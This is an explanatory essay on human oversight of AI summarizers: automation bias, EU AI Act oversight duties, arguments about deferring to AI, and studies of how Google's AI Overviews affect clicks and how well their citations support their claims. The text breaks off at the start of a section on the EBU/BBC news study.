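# Human Access to Raw Evidence When AI Summarizes, Filters and Reviews Information

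## What it means to check raw evidence, and why oversight depends on it

Raw evidence is the original material that a claim rests on, such as a message, an article, a court decision or a log, before an AI system has condensed it or selected parts of it. An AI intermediary is a system that selects, summarizes or describes that material for someone who could otherwise look at it directly. For example, a hospital manager has to decide whether to renew a catering contract. The manager reads a one-page AI summary of the auditors' 40-page report on the caterer, finds a recommendation to renew, and signs. Nobody opens the full report, although it is available in a shared folder.

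The decision may be good, but the signature reflects what the manager thought of the summary, and everyone who later relies on it will take it for a judgment about the kitchens. Whether that is harmless depends on how well the summary matches the report, which the manager cannot tell from the summary alone. Similarly, people searching the web open fewer outside websites when Google shows an AI summary above the links. Researchers call a search that ends without a visit to an outside website a zero-click search.

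An error of commission is a false or distorted statement in the output. If the manager reads in the summary that the auditors visited all twelve kitchens, but the report gives the number as nine, anyone who compares the two texts will find the mistake. An error of omission occurs when the output leaves out something important. Suppose the auditors wrote on page 31 that they recommend renewal only if the caterer replaces the refrigerators at two sites, and the summary drops the condition. Nothing in the summary points to page 31, so a manager who checks the summary line by line may be falsely reassured. Omissions are a particular concern for lawyers because one missing exception can reverse the effect of a ruling.

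Links back to the report help mainly with errors of commission. Provenance is a record that ties a statement to the exact place it came from, and an answer is supported (or grounded) when its linked sources contain its claims. An answer can be correct but unsupported, as when the summary gives the right contract price but links it to a page about staff training. A manager who follows that link can't use the page to check the price.

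### What a real check needs

People can check a source only if somebody has kept it. For an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, the source is a trace or transcript, which records its messages, actions and results in sequence. If the operator deletes the trace, only the agent's own report is left. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the section of the EU AI Act on organisations that use AI systems the law classes as high-risk, generally requires these organisations to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. This requirement does not necessarily cover the documents the system worked from.

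The person also needs access to the source, which a paywall or a missing folder permission can block, and then has to open it. Opening is the easiest step to measure because software records clicks, but it is the weakest evidence that the person checked the source, since someone can open a 40-page report and read none of it.

Helping people understand raw evidence is harder than giving them access to it. Programmers propose a change to a shared code base by submitting a pull request, which includes a description for reviewers and a diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. The diff is the raw evidence, but a reviewer who cannot follow it must rely on the description, even when the diff is freely available.

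Finally, the check must be independent, meaning that the system being checked neither chose nor wrote the evidence. Suppose the catering summary comes with three "key excerpts" from the report, and the manager finds that they match the summary. If the system left out page 31 when it wrote the summary, it may well have left it out again when it picked the excerpts. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives a programming example in which an AI agent writes a security fix, then writes the tests, and the tests pass. Those results are evidence only about what the tests cover, which may not include the original flaw.

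People often don't check the raw evidence even when they could. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output when a check would have shown the error, and research on it is much older than language models. Psychologists who studied cockpits and control rooms called the tendency automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition from that literature, in which people use automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the same literature, an operator makes an "omission" error by missing a problem because no alarm sounded, and a "commission" error by following a wrong instruction. Limited attention explains both. Accuracy can make the problem worse, because people trust a system that is usually right, and the more they trust it, the less likely they are to notice when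 it fails.

Sterz and colleagues call the overall results mixed. They also cite cases in which operators caught the machine's errors, and others in which people trusted a system too little and overrode correct outputs.

### Errors caught and errors left

When people check a smaller share of outputs, they catch a smaller share of the errors. The share of errors caught equals the share of outputs checked times the chance that a check finds an existing error. Here are two invented systems that each produce 1,000 outputs, with checks that find an existing error 70% of the time.

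| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 100 |
| Share of outputs checked | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 200 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 84 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 |
| Errors remaining | 116 | 93 |
| Share of errors caught | 42% | 7% |

The formula assumes that a person is as likely to check a wrong output as a right one. Someone who is good at spotting doubtful outputs would do better than the formula predicts.

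System B leaves fewer errors. Even if nobody checked anything, it would leave 100, compared with the other system's 116. An office that cares only about how many mistakes get through, and for which each mistake does about the same harm, should choose System B, which also saves hours of work.

That reasoning fails when errors share a cause. Say a summarizer regularly drops conditions attached to recommendations, and has done so in five reports. If each occurrence has a 42% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93%. At 7%, it is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. On average, the office using System A would first catch the fault by its second or third occurrence, and the office using System B by about its fourteenth. One catch is often enough to expose the whole pattern, so the share of errors caught determines how long a systematic fault lasts. A low total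 of errors offers little reassurance if most of the 93 affect the same kind of patient or contract.

People also use corrections to improve a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a radiologist fixes one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor a system's behaviour across many cases and retrain or redesign it. Systemic oversight needs data, and while System A's users supply 84 corrections, System B's users supply only seven, too few to show much of a pattern.

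The drop in reported errors is also misleading. A director who sees them fall from 84 to seven concludes that the new system is twelve times better, when it is only twice as good. The director could correct the estimate by also recording how many checks people made. Seven errors in 100 checks is 7%, and dividing by the 70% success rate gives the true error rate of 10%. But few offices know their success rate, and it may change, since people who rarely check may lose the skill. For errors of omission, the success rate may be close to zero from the start if people check by following the summary's own links.

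### Epistemic access, and what European law asks

The manager with the unopened report may lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which means that a person "has sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". It is one of their four conditions for effective oversight, by which they mean oversight that reduces risk. The overseer also needs causal power (a stop button that works, or a veto that others respect), self-control (enough attention and freedom to act), and fitting intentions (wanting to prevent the harm). On their account, a person with epistemic access, causal power and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. The conditions come from philosophical analysis, not measurement, though it is hard to see how oversight could work if any one of them were missing.

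The manager does not need to know everything in the audit, and an accurate summary may supply all that the decision requires. But the manager cannot tell from the summary alone whether it left out something the decision depends on, such as page 31. Raw evidence matters to oversight because it gives the manager a way to find out.

How far an organisation should go depends on why it wants a human there. In the drone-crash experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how knowledgeable people felt, which can differ from what they knew. Still, the paper sensibly concludes that designers should put epistemic access first when oversight exists to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, and may care less about it when the human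 is there mainly to improve performance. System B is therefore worrying if the human is there to prevent such outcomes, but tolerable if the main aim is performance.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of this into law. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets it out, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

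- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decline to use the system at all;
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

The article does not require overseers to open the material behind an output, or require anyone to give them access to it. The closest it comes to requiring an independent check is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. On automation bias, the duty is to enable awareness, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that it falls on the provider. Awareness seems a weak remedy, because the manager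 can know about automation bias and still lack the time to check the evidence behind each summary.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and were due to comply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates, and its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Most of those standards were still missing in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updates.

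Even then, Article 14 may not apply to many summary tools. A system that only performs a preparatory task for a listed kind of assessment can fall outside the high-risk class, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret this exemption narrowly. One could argue either way about whether it covers a tool that summarizes job applications for a recruiter. A tool that summarizes catering audits is unlikely to count as high-risk even without the exemption.

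### The case for relying on the summary

Even before AI, managers did not read every report. They relied on secretaries, deputies and consultants, and nobody thought a minister negligent for working from a civil servant's brief. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others.

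A stronger argument is that checking for oneself can make one's beliefs less accurate. Lange (2025) presents this as the track-record argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Suppose an adviser answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reader answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree 230 times, and the adviser will be right in 190 of those cases. A reader who always defers gets 950 questions right. A reader who gives both opinions equal weight and settles each disagreement with a coin toss gets 875 right. On this view, a reader should let a more reliable source's verdict replace their own reasons, because deferring only partially lowers accuracy.

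Lange acknowledges the appeal of this but rejects it for AI. Even a very reliable system can lack a fact that the user has, and its success elsewhere encourages the user to assume it has already taken that fact into account. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis also gives up medical reasons without getting any in return. Lange instead proposes treating the output as one strong reason among others. The user defers by default, but reconsiders when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account.

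This seems roughly right, but every exception depends on information from outside the output, which a person who sees only summaries will seldom have. The track-record argument has a similar dependence, because somebody must compile the track record by comparing outputs with sources. An auditor could do this instead of the manager, reading a random sample of the original reports to establish how far the summaries deserve trust, and hundreds of managers could then reasonably rely on the result. So the argument for deference shows that not everyone has to check everything. Someone still has to check, using evidence the system did not select, and often enough to notice when the system's reliability changes.

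Much of this applies equally to people. Secretaries leave things out, consultants pick the figures that suit them, and Dykstra concedes that groupthink and diffusion of responsibility are old problems. But Dykstra argues that organizations already have ways to hold human delegates accountable. A colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, and works slowly enough for meetings and audits to keep up. People also tend to show when they are unsure, in ways their colleagues learn to recognize. Current AI systems, Dykstra argues, write almost as fluently when their claims are poorly supported, so readers get little warning of what to check. Outsiders can also steer an AI system by planting text in the documents it reads, whereas manipulating a secretary takes some personal effort.

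Scale also matters because many people use the same AI system. A secretary who leaves page 31 out of a memo misleads one office, and a colleague with a different secretary may well bring up the refrigerators at the next meeting. If both offices use the same summarizer and it tends to drop conditions, neither manager knows what page 31 says when they meet, and their accounts agree.

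## Search: what happened when Google's AI summaries were removed

Google shows millions of people summaries from the same AI system. These summaries, called AI Overviews, are short answers that appear on the results page, usually above the list of websites, with links to some of the pages they draw on. They became a standard part of Google Search in the United States in May 2024. Users can still scroll down and open a website to read the original material.

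Soon after Google introduced AI summaries, publishers complained that fewer people were visiting their sites. Their traffic figures could not show whether the summaries were to blame, because other things on the web were changing at the same time. Agarwal and Sen (2026) addressed this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* with a field experiment that randomly assigned who saw the summaries.

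### The experiment

Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They installed a browser extension that let the researchers check the previous 20 days of browsing history and turn away people who rarely searched. Their registered plan for the study, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), set a target of about 1,500 participants, but 1,065 took part, for two weeks each. Data collection finished on 10 February.

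Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview in real time and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched. Over 95% of the people in the control and hidden-summary groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so it is unlikely that anyone clicked more to please the researchers.

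The extension also recorded when Google had a summary ready, even if the participant never saw it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search in both groups.

| | Control group | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches with an AI Overview** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches without one** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
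| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

An outside click is a click from the results page to another company's website, including through a link in the summary but not through an ad. The table shows the average number of outside clicks per search, so 0.38 means 38 clicks per 100 searches, some of which may have produced several. When Google had a summary ready, showing it cut outside clicks by 38%. The lower half of the table is a placebo test, covering searches where the extension had no summary to hide. The small differences between the groups on those searches are within what chance would produce.

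These figures come from the April 2026 draft. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and the marketing news site PPC Land describes that latest version in detail. It covers slightly fewer searches (68,089 instead of 70,132) and finds 0.37 clicks with the summary and 0.62 without, a fall of 39.8%. This section uses the April numbers except where the June revision is named, and the difference does not affect the argument.

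Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search instead of 0.23. When the summary was lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). Moving the summary down might not restore the clicks, because Google chose the positions and may put summaries lower on searches where people want a website anyway. Finding out would require an experiment that randomized the position.

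The kind of search seems to matter too. In the June revision, hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks per informational search, and these searches made up 71% of the sample. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, though the sample had fewer of those searches.

### The effect over all searches

The 38% fall applies only to searches that bring up a summary, which were 42% of the total. Taking 0.63 clicks for each of the other searches, the averages over all searches are:

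- with summaries: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 ≈ 0.53
- without summaries: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 ≈ 0.62

That is a fall of about 16%. The averages that Agarwal and Sen measured directly, 0.52 and 0.64, give a fall of 19%. The difference between the two estimates comes from searches without a summary, where the hidden-summary group happened to click slightly more. Since the extension did nothing on those searches, 16% is probably the better estimate.

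The change for each person is modest. Control-group members who stayed for the full two weeks made 98 searches on average, and hiding the summaries added seven to eight clicks to outside websites over that time, or about one every two days.

The overall effect grows as Google shows summaries more often. If they appeared on 60% of searches and had the same effect on each, the total fall would be about 22%. The 42% figure may already be out of date. Search Engine Journal reports that the marketing firm Ahrefs searched for the names of big brands and found summaries on 5 of 98 searches on 1 July 2026 and on 63 of 100 by 30 September. But many people who type a brand name just want the company's own website, so summaries on these searches may not reduce clicks much.

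### Did people lose anything?

Hiding the summaries did not change people's opinion of Google. On five-point scales, both groups gave Google an average of about 4 for overall satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding things. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries divert traffic without measurably improving the user's experience.

That may understate the summaries' value, because participants were rating Google Search in general and hardly any of them had noticed a change. A summary that saves someone 20 seconds could be useful without changing that rating. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, cite two randomized experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task, with accuracy similar to ordinary search when the AI was right.

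Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether people got the right answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a car-shopping experiment in which people were happier with an AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions. So the equal ratings don't show that the two groups were equally well informed.

The AI Mode group was much less happy, with ratings of around 3, and made only 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search. But many people in this group left the study early or installed another extension that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who left probably disliked AI Mode most, so the average rating is likely too high. They may also have cared most about reaching websites, in which case the click rate is too low. However, Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which raises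 the number of clicks per search. They treat the comparison as exploratory, which seems right.

### Pew's browsing data and Google's objection

Before the experiment, much of the debate centered on Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew examined the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, which included 68,879 different Google searches. Of those searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

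Google rejected the study. In a statement printed in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, the company said Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic. It also said it had seen no significant drop in the total traffic it sends to websites.

The same article adds its own objection that 68,879 searches are a minute fraction of Google's traffic. This objection is weak, because a sample's precision depends on how many people and searches are in it, and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they make up. Its second, stronger objection is that Pew did not know which summaries people had seen in March, so it ran each search again in April and noted whether one appeared. Because Google's summaries come and go, Pew must have put some searches in the wrong group. However, if those mistakes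 were random, they would have made the two groups look more alike, and the true gap would be wider than 8% against 15%.

A more serious difficulty is that the two groups contain different kinds of search. Summaries appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word, but on only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how many ounces make a pound may never have meant to open a website. In a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's own habits. The gap remained, but they still say their data cannot establish cause.

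Random assignment deals with this difficulty, because both groups made the same mix of searches. The extension also recorded each results page as it loaded, which avoids the problem of the April rerun. The experiment also gives an idea of how misleading a comparison like Pew's is likely to be. People in the control group made 0.38 outside clicks per search with a summary and 0.63 per search without one, a gap of 40%. The randomized comparison gives 38%, so in this sample at least, simply comparing the two kinds of search would have given nearly the right answer.

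Random assignment does not make a sample representative. The experiment's participants were paid research volunteers using desktop Chrome, so Google's complaint about unrepresentative searches applies to them at least as much as to Pew's panel, which Ipsos recruited by postal address to resemble the US population. The experiment also did not cover phones, where, as Chapekis and colleagues note, the sources may stay hidden until the user taps to see them.

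Google has also argued that AI features lead people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear sign of this, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 10% increase or decrease in searches. Total clicks to outside websites still rose when the summaries disappeared. Google also says the clicks it now sends are of higher quality, but PPC Land reports that the June revision found no difference in how long people stayed on the websites they opened, how often they left within ten seconds, or how often they went straight back to the results.

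Wikipedia's traffic data support the same conclusion. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared the English edition, which has many readers in the United States, with the German and French editions, whose readers mostly did not yet have the summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that exposure to the summaries cut traffic to English articles by about 15%. Agarwal and Sen point out that something else could have affected English Wikipedia in the same months. The randomized result is therefore stronger evidence.

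### A click is not a check

Many of the missing clicks would never have been checks. For example, somebody might want to know whether cooked rice is safe to freeze. Without a summary, they open a food-safety website and read the answer there, but they aren't checking anything because they have no AI answer to compare it with. With a summary, they read two sentences and close the tab. The experiment records a lost click because the person didn't open the source, but they haven't skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

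So the missing clicks measure how often a summary replaces the original, not how often people verify summaries. Clicks on the links inside a summary are a closer measure of verification, and they are rare. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put them at about 8% of all clicks. Based on Pew's figures, roughly one in nine clicks from a page with a summary went to a link inside it. Even these clicks may not be checks, because people also follow the links to read more or buy something.

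People did not reliably read sources even before Google added AI summaries. With the summaries hidden, 54% of searches still ended without a visit to an outside website. Presumably, some people found what they needed in the short excerpts under each result, and others gave up or tried a different search.

Accepting a summary without opening a source is often fine. Someone who wants a mountain's height for a crossword loses little if the answer is wrong, and checking an encyclopedia would waste their time. But the click data cannot separate this search from one about mixing two medicines, because both count as informational. A few unchecked medical answers could do more harm than thousands of unchecked answers about mountains. Of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 327 cited no source, leaving readers no link to follow. This was more likely for longer,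 more complex and riskier questions. Even when a summary includes links, they may not support its answer.

Counting clicks can also miss other ways of checking a summary. A nurse may already know the right dose, a careful reader may compare the summary with the excerpts below it, and others may search again in different words. If the summaries had led many people to search again, the control group, which saw them, should have searched noticeably more than the group without them. The difference was about five searches in 98, well within the range expected by chance.

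Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen tested what people believed after searching. Fewer people probably read the original sources when a summary appears, which would make an error in the summary more likely to go unnoticed. How many more false beliefs this causes, if any, remains unknown.

### Studies that looked for checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about whether they check AI results, 75% said they did at least sometimes, and 13% said always. One person who didn't check said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

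This doesn't contradict the click data, since someone who checks one answer in 50 can honestly say "sometimes". But people may also be describing what they intend to do. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a study in which people using ChatGPT or Google wrote about their searches, three entries mentioned an intention to verify something but described no check. Kelley and colleagues found that about 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but this wouldn't catch an error that looks plausible.

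In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention the references to the students. Hover and click rates for the references were below 25% on every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. These rates are surprisingly low for students whose task was to judge accuracy.

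A study of 12 students can show very little, though, and is best treated as a reason to run a larger one. If three people in a random sample of 12 do something, the share of the whole population who would do it could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 57%. These students came from one university, which makes the results even harder to generalize, and there were far too few of them to rank nine systems. Mouse tracking is also an imperfect guide to what someone has read.

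Almost all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review record whether people relied on an AI answer, but few directly observe whether people doubted or checked it. One exception is *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), which is much larger than the student study. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right half the time. One question asked which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The correct answer is Colombia, but the chatbot's answer was Venezuela for some participants. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

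People split into 82 who opened pages other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 who never opened one. The more a person trusted chatbots in general, the less likely they were to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, so they showed no ability to pick out the answers that most needed checking. This fits the assumption behind the earlier calculation of errors caught.

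People who visited more non-AI pages were not clearly more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. Those who consulted a second AI tool did better overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. The second tool therefore seems to have reassured people more than it helped them catch mistakes.

Looking things up may still be useful, and would probably work better on a question that one reliable page settles. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a person who searched the web could easily run into the same mistake again. The researchers also did not assign how many pages each person opened, and people may have opened more when they were already confused.

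People probably check less in everyday life than participants did in this study. Participants earned a little extra for correct answers, had a search button on screen and knew that the extension was recording the pages they opened. When they looked for evidence, they almost always found it themselves. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links, so counting clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of the checking.

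## AI answers and news: whether the linked sources support them

The pages linked in an AI answer may not contain its claims. Few people follow these links, so most of the evidence on this comes from audits. An auditor splits an answer into separate statements, opens the linked pages, and judges whether they contain each statement.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with an answer that has seven statements and five linked sources. The paper excludes one statement that doesn't address the question and, for each of the other six, records which sources the answer cites and which sources contain the statement. None of the five sources contains the third statement, so one of the six relevant statements is unsupported. Four of the answer's seven citations lead to a source that contains the statement it is cited for, which gives a citation accuracy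 of 4/7, or 57%.

The two measures differ because an answer can cite the wrong page from its own list. In the example, the sixth statement cites a source that doesn't contain it, although another of the five does. A reader who follows that citation would have to check the other pages to find the support.

Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. To judge that, the auditor needs another source for the right answer. When someone asked Google what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, its AI Overview linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. A false answer can also be fully supported by its source. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's AI answer ranked him first among hot-dog-eating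 tech journalists and cited his win.

### Google's answers became more accurate and harder to check

The New York Times asked the AI startup Oumi to audit Google's AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI created to test AI models. The startup analysed 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and repeated the test in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

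Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and collected the passages behind its links. One AI model judged whether the overview answered the question correctly. Another, Oumi's HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each of the overview's claims. People checked a small sample of both models' judgments. The first two rows below come from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, and the third follows from them.

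| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that their links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54% | 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40% |

Oumi's own figure for the bottom right cell is 39%, and the difference is probably due to rounding. A reader in February was more likely to get the right answer than one in October, but less likely to be able to confirm all of it from the links.

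Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". The company said that SimpleQA itself contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for.

Errors in the answer key could distort the accuracy figures, though probably not by much. Google prefers a fact-checked version of the test with about a quarter of the questions, but Oumi says Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. The errors matter even less for the support figures, because that check compares an overview with its linked sources, not the answer key. They also can't easily explain a change between two rounds that used the same questions.

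The complaint about unrepresentative searches is stronger, because SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in advance, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google's answers to everyday searches are therefore probably right more than 91% of the time. This also weakens the article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. The Decoder also notes that the study doesn't compare AI Overviews with ordinary search results, which contain mistakes too.

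There are two further reasons to think that 56% is too high. Many of Google's links jump to a particular passage, and Oumi kept only overviews in which every link did. HallOumi++ then compared the claims with those passages, so a claim could count as unsupported even if a reader could find support for it elsewhere on the page.

The other reason is that the checker may be too strict. Oumi reports almost no mistakes by HallOumi++, but the hand check covered only 25 accurate overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?*, the audit of medical AI Overviews, used an earlier public version of the tool and compared 100 of the tool's verdicts with human ones. The tool and the humans disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those cases the humans found support that the tool had missed. HallOumi++ is newer and more accurate, so its bias may be smaller.

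Both problems also affected the October figure, so they are a poor explanation for the rise from 37% to 56%. A change in the length of Google's answers is a more likely one.

### From single claims to whole answers

*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, which covers the same product in March and April 2026, classified only 11% of 98,020 claims as unsupported. This doesn't necessarily contradict Oumi's figure of 56%, which is a share of answers rather than claims. Oumi counts a whole answer as unsupported if even one of its claims is.

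If each claim independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.89⁷) of containing at least one unsupported claim.

| Claims in the answer | Chance that at least one lacks support |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 13 | 78% |

This is only an illustration, since the two audits used different questions and checks. Claims in the same answer also aren't independent. AI Overviews in the March and April sample had about 13 claims each, so the formula predicts that 78% would contain an unsupported claim, but the measured figure was 58%. Unsupported claims tend to cluster, and in 64 overviews no claim had support, which leaves fewer unsupported claims among the rest. Answers also vary in length, and short ones are more likely to have no unsupported claims.

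The table also shows that Oumi's figure could have risen from 37% to 56% just because answers grew from four claims to seven, without any claim becoming less reliable. Oumi writes that the rate of hallucination, its word for unsupported claims, went up with Gemini 3, but it gives a claim-level figure only for that model, where the links supported 67% of claims. Without the matching figure for Gemini 2, it is hard to know how much of the rise came from longer answers.

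Readers rarely need every claim in an AI answer. Someone who asks when Bob Marley's home became a museum wants the year. If the linked page confirms the year but doesn't mention a detail about the garden, Oumi counts the answer as not fully supported, although the reader could have checked the year. The answer-level figure is the right one for someone who plans to copy the whole overview into a report.

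*Measuring Google AI Overviews* also separates three kinds of failure. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the point. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of its sources mentioned. The researchers label such claims "omitted" because the cited pages lack them, not because the overview left something out. For another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. For example, an overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other.

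The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers could not read social media and video pages, and 5,658 of the claims judged unsupported came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather searches also raised the measured rate, because forecasts had changed by the time the crawler reached the cited page. The checking model agreed with human judges on 98 of 100 verdicts, and in the other two it rated the support higher than they did.

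The medical audit produced a much worse result, as the comparison below shows.

| Audit | Questions | Text the checker compared with each claim | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Trending searches, over half about sport | All cited pages in full | 89% |
| Oumi | SimpleQA | Linked passages | 67% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Detailed health questions | Cited pages | 57% |

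The 57% estimate corrects for the strict checker and has a margin of error from 45% to 69%. The uncorrected figure is 47%. The estimate covers only claims with a citation that the researchers could check. Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements in these overviews.

Health was the best-supported category in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, with support for 95% of claims. The gap between that figure and the medical audit's 57% is so large that the choice of checker doesn't obviously explain all of it. The trending searches produced only 74 health overviews and were probably much simpler than the audit's questions, which were written to test AI health advice and had a median length of 31 words. Support in the audit also fell somewhat as the questions became more complex. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence that an overview's claims will be supported when someone asks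 about an unusual combination of symptoms.

In the medical audit, how well the sources supported an overview had almost no relation to how accurate and complete it was. The researchers scored each overview for accuracy and completeness against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The correlation between this combined score and support was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40%, and those with citations scored 39%. When the researchers repeated the analysis on short questions, the correlation was 0.06, which is still very weak.

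The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the links would not show where the answer came from, even when they support it. They may still help a reader who opens them. Their presence doesn't mean the answer is accurate, yet the researchers cite earlier work in which people trusted AI answers more when they came with citations.

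### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

News is harder to audit with a fixed answer key because the right answer can change overnight, so journalists judged the answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The BBC led this study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

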